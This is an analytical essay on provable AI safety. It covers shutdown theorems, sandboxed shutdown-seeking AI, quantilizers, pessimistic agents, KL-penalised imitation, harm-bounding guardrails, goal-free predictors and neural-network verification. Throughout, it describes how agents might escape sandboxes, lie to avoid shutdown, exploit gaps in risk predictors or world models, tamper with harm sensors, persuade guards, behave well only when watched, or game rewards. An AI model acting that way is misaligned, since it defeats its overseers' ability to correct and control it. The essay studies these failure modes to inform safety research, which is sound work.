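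Most of C comes from the low-impact margin, so a designer can tighten the bound by changing the weights. With weights of 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, C is about 9, and the same error allows a failure rate of at most 0.9%.

Showing that the error is small is harder. Nayebi's abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over cases, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A utility that is wrong by 0.1 in one case in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.00000001, but its largest error is still 0.1, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Rare cases are also the hardest to find by testing, and a capable planner may search for the ones where its learned utility is too high.

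### Why the multi-step theorem covers so little

Nayebi extends the result to a series of decisions, in which the assistant can also create other agents that inherit its utilities. It maximises the sum of its scores over T rounds, discounted by γ. Correcting a bad move in one round might change the score in every later round, so the proof requires each margin to be larger than the most that those changes could cost:

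Δ > 2M × γ/(1 − γ)

M is the highest score the assistant could get in one round if every term were at its maximum size. When B is 1, M equals the sum of the five weights.

Nayebi doesn't mention how severely this condition limits γ. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and the weights on deference, switch access and truthfulness are all larger than that weight, so M is more than four times the margin. The condition can then hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 1/9.

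The other two margins lower the limit further, to 1/11 when c_min is −1 and 1/20 when it is −0.5. For the example weights, M is 1.61 and the smallest margin is 0.03, so γ has to be below about 0.0092, which means the assistant values the next round less than a hundredth as much as the current one.

An appendix to Nayebi's July 2025 version gives a much higher limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1. It gets this by raising the weight on low impact while keeping it below the three weights above it. But those three weights then have to rise too, and they also count towards M. The version published in February 2026 has the same margin condition. For higher values of γ, the appendix recommends clipping rewards, which means capping them. Clipping the task reward can't remove the limit of 1/11, because that limit applies even if the task is worth nothing.

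At a γ of 1/11, the warehouse robot that earned 2 a minute in the depot would value the off switch at 0.1 and the depot at about 0.018, so it would turn itself off even without safety terms. The multi-step theorem therefore covers agents so short-sighted that they already have little instrumental reason to resist shutdown.

A sharper proof might raise the limit, but some limit seems necessary with these utilities. The assistant scores 1 for deference in every round that it waits, and Nayebi's definitions appear to give it nothing for deference once it is off. In a long game with γ at 0.9, staying on is worth up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 in future deference. A lie lowers its score by 0.4, because truthfulness falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and the extra impact in that round lowers it by at most another 0.1. If one lie would stop the human from turning it off, a patient assistant should tell it, because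 the reward for deference gives it a reason to preserve itself.

The error bound also deteriorates quickly as the number of rounds grows. The theorem multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

Because 1/γ must be more than 11, this factor is above 16,000 for five rounds and two billion for ten. The bound is therefore useful over more than a few rounds only if the assistant's error is almost zero.

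Another part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents with a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If the assistant commits no failures, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this upper bound is 99.6%.

The last clause gives the condition under which people benefit overall. Let g be the lowest expected task value in any round without a failure. Nayebi notes that the clause is vacuous unless g is at least B. But B is the highest value the task can have, so g must equal B, and the clause then allows no error. It therefore guarantees a benefit only from a flawless assistant that achieves the best possible result in every round.

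This seems to be a weakness of the proof rather than of the design. The proof compares the assistant with immediate shutdown, and allows that shutdown might be worth B in every round. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and a flawless assistant gains 0.6 each round. People benefit, but the theorem's lower bound is −0.4 per round before discounting. A proof that used the true value of shutdown could avoid the problem.

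None of this affects the one-step theorem, which doesn't depend on γ. Nayebi presents his framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

### An agent that wants to be off

Thornley's theorem predicts that an agent that prefers being off will press the button. Soares and colleagues' desiderata rule out such an agent, but *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes building one. Similar ideas appear in earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

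The primary goal of Conitzer's AI is to be shut down. Its secondary goal is to do useful work, which is the best it can do while it is too weak to reach the off switch. If it becomes more powerful than its makers expected, it turns itself off. Designs that rely on people to press the button need them to recognise the danger and then give up a system that is making them money. Conitzer's AI would have its own reason to use its growing abilities to shut itself down.

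To make this safe, Conitzer puts the AI inside two sandboxes, or enclosed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast off switch just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability should give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox before it can escape from the outer one. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. The AI could then turn itself off if it gained free access to the internet or could persuade a person to visit the site for it. An AI that was becoming good at manipulation could also get out of the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided the puzzles were easier than manipulating someone.

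Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores for its different capabilities, and gives an informal theorem that developers will never create a dangerous one. It assumes that for every dangerous list of capabilities, there is a lower list such that:

- (a) an AI with at least those lower capabilities can leave the inner sandbox
- (b) developers will test an AI between the lower list and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger
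- (c) that AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs

The proof is that if developers had created a dangerous AI, they would already have tested a weaker one that turned itself off, and they would have stopped development at that point.

Suppose we score hacking and persuasion from 0 to 10. An AI with 8 for both is dangerous, and one with 6 for both can leave the inner sandbox and reach the shutdown button. If developers test an AI with 7 for both, it turns itself off and the developers stop. If they go straight from 5 to 9, the first AI that can reach the button can already do serious harm, and safety depends on whether it goes directly to the button. An AI with 9 for hacking and 3 for persuasion may be dangerous too, but it can't use an exit that requires 6 for both. The developers therefore need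 to think of every dangerous combination and build an exit for each.

The assumption that the AI will press the button immediately is also doubtful. It might first build other AIs to keep it off, or rearrange the world so that its plan can't fail. If its goal is to press the button, it may find a way to do so without shutting down, and if its goal is to be off, it may find a more destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, but training might still produce an AI with a different goal. Even an AI with the right goal might delay if it had also learned to finish every task it receives.

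An AI that takes the goal of shutting down seriously could also cause trouble. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should do what it hopes similar agents will do, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. An AI that reasoned this way might stay on long enough to help other AIs shut themselves down. Conitzer thinks stating the goal more carefully might prevent this, for instance by requiring the AI to shut down without help from other AIs.

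People could come to depend on an AI that had failed for years to reach its button, and then lose it suddenly when it succeeded. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI can either use at once or never use. An AI might also spend its time looking for the exit instead of working, although he expects that designers could make it rational for the AI to give up after a short search.

Conitzer points out that we can't even prove, in general, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures does no harm. Developers might accidentally release an AI that turns out to be good for people, and the shutdown goal would deprive them of it. A proof would have to assume that people want an AI to be off whenever its capabilities make them uncomfortable.

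Two of the four assumptions are that developers increase capabilities in small enough steps to get a warning, and that they stop when they get one. But after a shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. Conitzer worries that competing developers would keep doing this, each accepting a little more risk, until an AI had a dangerous ability for which nobody had built an exit.

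## Proofs that limit how hard an agent optimises

The shutdown designs all change the agent's goal. Another family of guarantees leaves the goal unchanged, including any mistakes in it, and restricts how the agent searches for ways to achieve it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. Her example, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same goal starts from a *trusted distribution* P, which might give the probability that a competent human trader would take each action. It ranks the actions by its utility function, then chooses at random from the best fraction q, with probabilities proportional to P. When q is 1, it imitates the trader, and as q approaches 0, it takes the best action that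 the trader might take.

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer ignores the worst 99% of what the trader might do, so each action in the remaining 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is the cost to people of action a, which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trader's. Suppose the only cost is 1 for a crash, and the trader causes a crash one time in a thousand. The trader's expected cost is then 0.001. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1, so it causes a crash at most one time in ten. A maximiser would cause a crash every time if crashes paid best.

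Designers don't need a formula for the cost. They only need a trader whose average cost would still be acceptable if it were 100 times higher. If that average is all they know, a rule can guarantee the bound only if it never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as the trader does, because all the cost might come from that action. Among the rules that meet this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

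A rough version is easy to build. The agent asks the trader for 100 plans and carries out the one it ranks highest. It can cause a crash only if at least one of the 100 plans would, and the chance of that is also below 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple, whereas an agent that optimised as hard as possible might choose only among bad options.

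The ratio that makes a quantilizer safer also makes it less useful. If the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on a brilliant plan, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning and is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance. It is more favourable to *myopic* training, which makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. This gives an agent less incentive to develop elaborate schemes, and need not hinder its performance on short tasks.

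### Long plans and bad habits

The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, because the factor in the bound grows from 1/q for one step to (1/q)ⁿ for n steps. Suppose a market manipulation requires three unusual trades, and the trader makes each with a probability of 1%. The trader makes all three one time in a million. If each trade ranks highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 makes all three every time, which is a million times as often. Even with two steps, the factor is 10,000, so a trusted cost of 0.001 gives a bound of 10, which is useless if the worst possible cost is 1.

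Harms that arise separately at each step are less of a problem, because their bounds add up instead of multiplying. But if the bound is 0.1 per step, the total bound still reaches 1 after ten steps.

The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 100 however long the plans are, but then it can hardly improve on the trader at any single step. An agent that quantilizes each of 44 decisions separately can discard only the worst tenth of its options each time if it is to stay within a factor of about 100.

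Harmful behaviour in the trusted distribution is a more basic problem. If one trader in 100 commits fraud, and fraud is the most profitable thing that any of them does, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always commits fraud. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the rate to 10%, which is still ten times the traders' own rate. The bound holds in both cases, but it gives little protection because the trusted distribution already includes fraud.

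Quantilizing does not remove the instrumental pressures in the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers in their results on retargetable decision procedures, so a quantilizer can still favour keeping its options open under most goals. The trusted distribution only limits how far this tendency can go.

### Pessimistic agents

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. An agent could start without one if it learned from a human as it worked and was cautious about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020) construct such an agent in theory in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

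The agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses. It lets a human mentor choose the action when this worst-case value is zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more.

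Such an agent might run a company's servers, where nobody has ever deleted the backups. One of its hypotheses is true, and another is identical except that all reward stops forever once someone deletes the backups. The observations so far can't distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the agent still considers the second hypothesis, so deleting the backups has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

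This works for any event that a program could detect from the agent's history within set limits on computing, even if nobody knows how to write that program. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to the gloomy twin. Cohen and Hutter prove that

Pr(the agent never causes the event for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in 100,000, a β of 0.9999999 gives a bound of 99%, but a β of 0.999 gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing.

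With the same probability, an unprecedented event therefore has no instrumental value for the agent. A paperclip maximiser built this way would still aim to make as many paperclips as possible, but it would expect to gain nothing from a takeover, because no takeover has ever happened.

The proof assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter point out that this assumption would be harmless if the hypotheses included every world a program could simulate, but the calculations would then be intractable. The theorem also covers only events that the agent causes, so the mentor can still delete the backups. Doing so sets a precedent and refutes the twin, after which the agent may delete backups too.

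Pessimism also rules out good things that have never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cure a disease unless its mentor takes the decisive step. It can still outdo the mentor at familiar things. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to favour the better one. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they do not bound how long this takes.

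### Staying close to an imitation

Chatbot developers already use a looser version of the trusted distribution. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and penalise it for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*:

KL(agent ‖ base) = Σ agent(a) × log₂(agent(a)/base(a))

Here agent(a) and base(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the base model assign to action a. An agent that always takes an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model has a divergence of about 20 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most about 6.6 bits.

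*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail even if the people whom the base model imitates are entirely safe. The agent stays close to the imitation rather than to the people themselves. Suppose the people would never delete the backups, but the imitation, because of its uncertainty about them, gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that deletes the backups 1% of the time is then at zero distance from the imitation, even though its distance from the people is infinite.

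The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can describe. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator also considers a rival hypothesis that they behave that way until some particular new event occurs, and then do whatever earns the most reward. The training data fits both hypotheses equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. If describing the change takes 20 extra bits, the rival gets about a millionth of the original's weight.

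The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward permanently, for a total penalty of about 20 bits. Unless the penalty is very strict, it also permits the agent to seize control of the reward from people if that is the only way to secure the maximum. The reward-seeking agent uses an untestable rival hypothesis to justify its behaviour, although such a hypothesis makes Cohen and Hutter's pessimist cautious.

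Giving the imitator more training data hardly helps. It affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In an experiment to test whether anything similar happens in practice, an agent was trained to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base model. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL divergence from the base model accumulated in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little.

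With the smaller of two KL budgets, about 14 bits, the agent fell silent less consistently. An agent within that budget should behave in a way that occurs in roughly one conversation in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts above the agents' in 85% to 89% of comparisons.

In the experiment, an agent used a small budget to switch to simple behaviour that people would not show, which supports part of the theory. However, silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, and neither the agent nor the base model was capable enough to test the more alarming prediction.

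Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose that under one plausible model she approves a request 90% of the time and deletes the backups 10% of the time, while under another she always approves. The lowest probabilities are 90% for approval and 0% for deletion, and the imitator uses the remaining 10% to ask for help. If the true model of her is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does, so an agent at a finite distance from the imitator never does anything she would never do.

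Such an agent has to stop and ask, though less often over time. It also gives up some of what a superhuman system could achieve by acting in ways no human would. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman". Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator with a real model. The obvious substitute is a group of separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it when a catastrophe is possible.

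### Bounding the chance of harm

A guardrail, a system separate from the agent, can apply the same caution to one action at a time by blocking any proposed action whose chance of harm is too high. But that chance depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than hers.

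Suppose three theories remain after the evidence is in:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 2.6%. A guardrail that used this average and blocked anything above 5% would allow the action, even though the real risk is 40% if C is true.

Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest prediction among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. If α is 0.1, C is not plausible and the bound is 2%. If α is 0.01, C is plausible, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action.

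They prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then the true theory stays plausible at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When it does, the bound holds for every action at every time. This works because the true theory generates the evidence, so its probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its initial value. But if the true theory starts at 1% and the designers accept a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail must then account for some theories that are almost certainly false.

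An experiment with a ten-armed slot machine measured how much reward is lost by using this guardrail. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so profit and safety conflict. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, so the guarantee brought no clear advantage in practice.

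The bound also applies to each action separately, so if 25 independent actions each have a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The caution does help against one kind of cheating, in which an agent tampers with the instrument that records harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the instrument has recorded harm" predict the same observations until someone tampers with the instrument, so the guardrail keeps both under consideration. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records count as evidence for the wrong theory.

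### Predictors without goals

The guardrail needs a system that predicts harm honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training one that has no goals of its own, as part of a design called Scientist AI. A system with no final goals would have no instrumental goals either, and so no reason to preserve itself or gain power. It could still accurately predict the behaviour of an agent that does have goals, such as a paperclip maximiser.

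They think today's systems pick up unintended goals in two ways: by imitating text from people who have goals, and by being rewarded for the effects of their answers. To prevent the first, the training data distinguish "Author A wrote X" from "X is true". A plea not to be switched off then becomes evidence about its author instead of something to imitate. To prevent the second, training is *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a predictor because of what its predictions bring about.

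Rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough, because some predictions are self-fulfilling. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces any probability between 25% and 75% that the number will rise, that becomes the real probability. A predictor could therefore push the number towards a target while making only accurate forecasts.

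A consequence-invariant predictor must treat increases and decreases in a number symmetrically. If it nudges the number up from 5 towards 10, it must also nudge it down from −5 towards −10, so it can't steer towards 10 from every starting point. But it could still steer towards 0, because changing the sign leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process rather than of every predictor that arises during training, and they acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

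Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even behind a guardrail:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If random, untrained predictors are sorted into bands by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and there is no guarantee.

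The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but prove neither. To cause the harms they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions. They expect this to be rare among random predictors, and training has no signal that would push a predictor towards this. A sceptic could answer that training might favour such predictors by accident. If the easiest way for a network to predict well also makes it plan towards goals, C could be very large.

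The theorem doesn't cover harm from a single wrong answer, honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. It also measures danger by what the evidence supports, so it leaves out hazards the data give no reason to expect.

Training on real-world results is a direct way to make a system effective, and this approach gives it up. The predictor also withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. This is safe only if the user can safely go without an answer, which may not be true of a doctor in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle retain the predictive power of an ordinary language model, but they have not tested this.

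### From predictions to actions

Someone still has to act on the predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor supervises it by forecasting the likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists possible plans, uses the predictor to estimate how many paperclips each would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The predictor has no goals, but the combined system is a paperclip maximiser. If disabling the off switch would lead to more paperclips, an accurate predictor's estimates will reflect that, and the program will disable the switch.

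Bengio and colleagues propose keeping all the goal-seeking in explicit code that people can audit, and letting the predictor veto plans it predicts will cause harm. This improves on a goal hidden in a trained network, but the veto requires a definition of harm, which they leave to the designers. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem. They don't think the veto needs one that good, because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding harm. But the program that searches for plans does put pressure on the definition, since it benefits from any harmful plan that gets past the veto.

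An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan a risk predictor will allow can benefit from the predictor's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, asking how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as safe when it is harmful. An agent that searches 100,000 plans will come across about ten of these, and it will choose one if it expects that plan to produce the most paperclips. An agent that takes the best of 100 plans has at most a 1% chance of considering one, but it is just as unlikely to find an equally rare good plan.

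## The assumptions about the world and the trained system

An agent can exploit a risk predictor's mistakes because the guarantee holds in a model, while the agent acts in the world. Supporters of provable safety accept this but think people can make the models good enough where it matters. Critics think the models needed for the worst dangers are out of reach, and that a proof about an ideal agent may not apply to a trained network.

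### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof is people's most powerful tool for controlling machines more intelligent than themselves. Such a machine may outwit any tester, but it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that has no proof of safety.

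Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is to secure the things that a badly behaved AI system might use, so it doesn't depend on giving AI systems good goals. Programs would be *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a proof that running it meets some specification. Powerful chips would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of these checks.

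Dalrymple and colleagues point to the poor record of testing and use bridges to show how theory can improve safety. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Bridge engineering is good evidence that builders should understand what they build, but weaker evidence that they should have to prove it safe. Engineers estimate the load on a bridge and then build it to bear much more. Their estimates work partly because drivers aren't trying to find the bridge's weakest joint.

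Dalrymple wrote the paper while at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up the Safeguarded AI programme to fund this kind of research.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of a guarantee by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
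| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
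| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
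| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models, safety specifications and verifiers on separate scales, and suggests that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A benchmark such as *Instrumental Choices* is at level 2. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. For example, a two-page proof about a black-box simulator is easy to check, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the simulator.

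Some tasks need very little modelling. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another of their examples, a household robot that must never harm anyone, needs more modelling because the model has to include homes and the people who live in them.

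### Every route to harm

Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a model that should include all future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification, and that should err on the side of caution where possible.

DNA synthesisers show how demanding a safety proof can be. Engineers need a list of sequences and a model of the machine to prove that it never makes anything on the list. That proof looks practical, but it wouldn't stop an AI from designing a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, engineers need to know what every possible sequence would do in a human body.

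The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological knowledge such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and an accurate model would also need quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

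Proponents of formal guarantees answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. But it may become too weak to use. Suppose a model can only establish that a new sequence has a 0 to 60% chance of being harmful. A verifier that requires a chance below 1% has to reject it, and will reject many useful new medicines for the same reason.

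They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are the ones that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, an AI could carry out an attack with a model of a single weakness in a single power station, while a proof of safety would need a model that covers every weakness in every station. The AI's own model might also be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

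Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write world models, whether or not a proof based on them is strong enough for the dangers in question.

For some dangers, it is easier to verify the target than the attacker. Suppose a company wants to prove that its AI agent will never damage anyone else's computers. The agent might send an ordinary-looking request to a database abroad and trigger an unknown bug, so the proof would need a model of every program on the internet. The owner of the database has much less to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and a proof of that would hold regardless of who sent the request. But every system worth attacking would need its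 own proof, and an AI could still do harm through any system without one.

### People as part of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists everything a person might do and the verifier checks that the specification holds in every case.

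Suppose an AI is kept in a building and can send messages to a guard who can open the door. If the list of the guard's possible actions includes opening the door, no one can prove that the door stays shut. The designers could ban messages, which would make the AI almost useless, or change the lock so that no guard can open it alone.

Or they could assume that no message, whatever came before it, has more than one chance in a thousand of persuading the guard. Even then, the risk that she is persuaded at some point over 1,000 messages could be as high as 63%. The assumption is also a guess about how persuasive a machine can be, and she may never have dealt with one this capable.

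### Why strong planners find the gaps

Planning can lead an agent to a gap in the world model, just as it can lead the agent to a mistake in a risk predictor.

Suppose a factory's AI has to dispose of waste as cheaply as possible, and the verifier approves any plan in which no waste reaches the river. Treating the waste costs 5 and pumping it into the ground costs 1. The verifier's model of the world leaves out groundwater, so it approves both plans and the AI chooses to pump. This can poison wells even though the AI has no goal of doing so. The river rule excludes the cheap, harmful plans that the designers thought of, so the cheapest remaining plan may well be a harmful one that they didn't think of.

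Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose many plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will overrate it on average by about 1.5 if it compares 10 plans, 3.2 if it compares 1,000, and 4.9 if it compares a million. The overestimate grows because a longer search finds larger errors, even though the model is no less accurate.

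This also affects the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a run of n steps, which holds only if the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step the agent actually takes. Engineers might measure an error rate of one in a thousand on ordinary steps, while the agent's plan consists mostly of unusual steps where the rate is far higher.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to relieve this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once no waste reaches the river, the AI gains nothing by making the river even cleaner. But the pressure in the factory comes from the task, which rewards every saving.

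They also recommend monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs. For example, a self-driving car that meets conditions outside its model would switch to a backup system, which follows a shorter list of safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions. This works if the monitor can detect the problem, but it will miss problems in anything it doesn't measure, as a sensor in a river would miss a problem in a well.

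### From the theorem's agent to a trained network

A proof about an agent's goals also assumes that the agent has those goals. Nayebi's theorem, for example, is about an assistant that adds up five weighted scores, and the theorem allows only small errors in those scores. A developer would have to train a network with rewards based on the scores and hope that the network came to pursue them.

Dalrymple and colleagues list among the central arguments for taking AI risk seriously that a system may not adopt a goal even if developers specify it correctly. This is goal misgeneralisation, as happened with the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. An assistant trained to wait for approval might similarly learn to wait only when someone is likely to notice. If someone always notices in training, it will act the same there as an assistant that has learned to wait every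 time. The theorem would apply to the assistant that always waits, but the company might have deployed the other one.

### Proving things about a network

A neural network is a long calculation, so researchers can try to prove things about it directly. A tiny one might take a number x between −1 and 1 and compute

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to carry ranges through the calculation. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the bound because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be large. We can instead split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, and if x is below 0, then a is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

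The most successful tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, combines much sharper ranges with the same sort of splitting. It won an annual competition in 2025 and 2026. But each "max" may need a split, so a network with 300 of them could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools avoid nearly all of these cases on some problems and run out of time on others.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest classifies photographs, and some of the problems set for it allow only one pixel to change.

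Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is especially hard to verify. One set of problems in the competition used deliberately small image-classifying transformers, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. The task was to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the network's answer. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

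*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools and still describes neural-network verification as an open problem.

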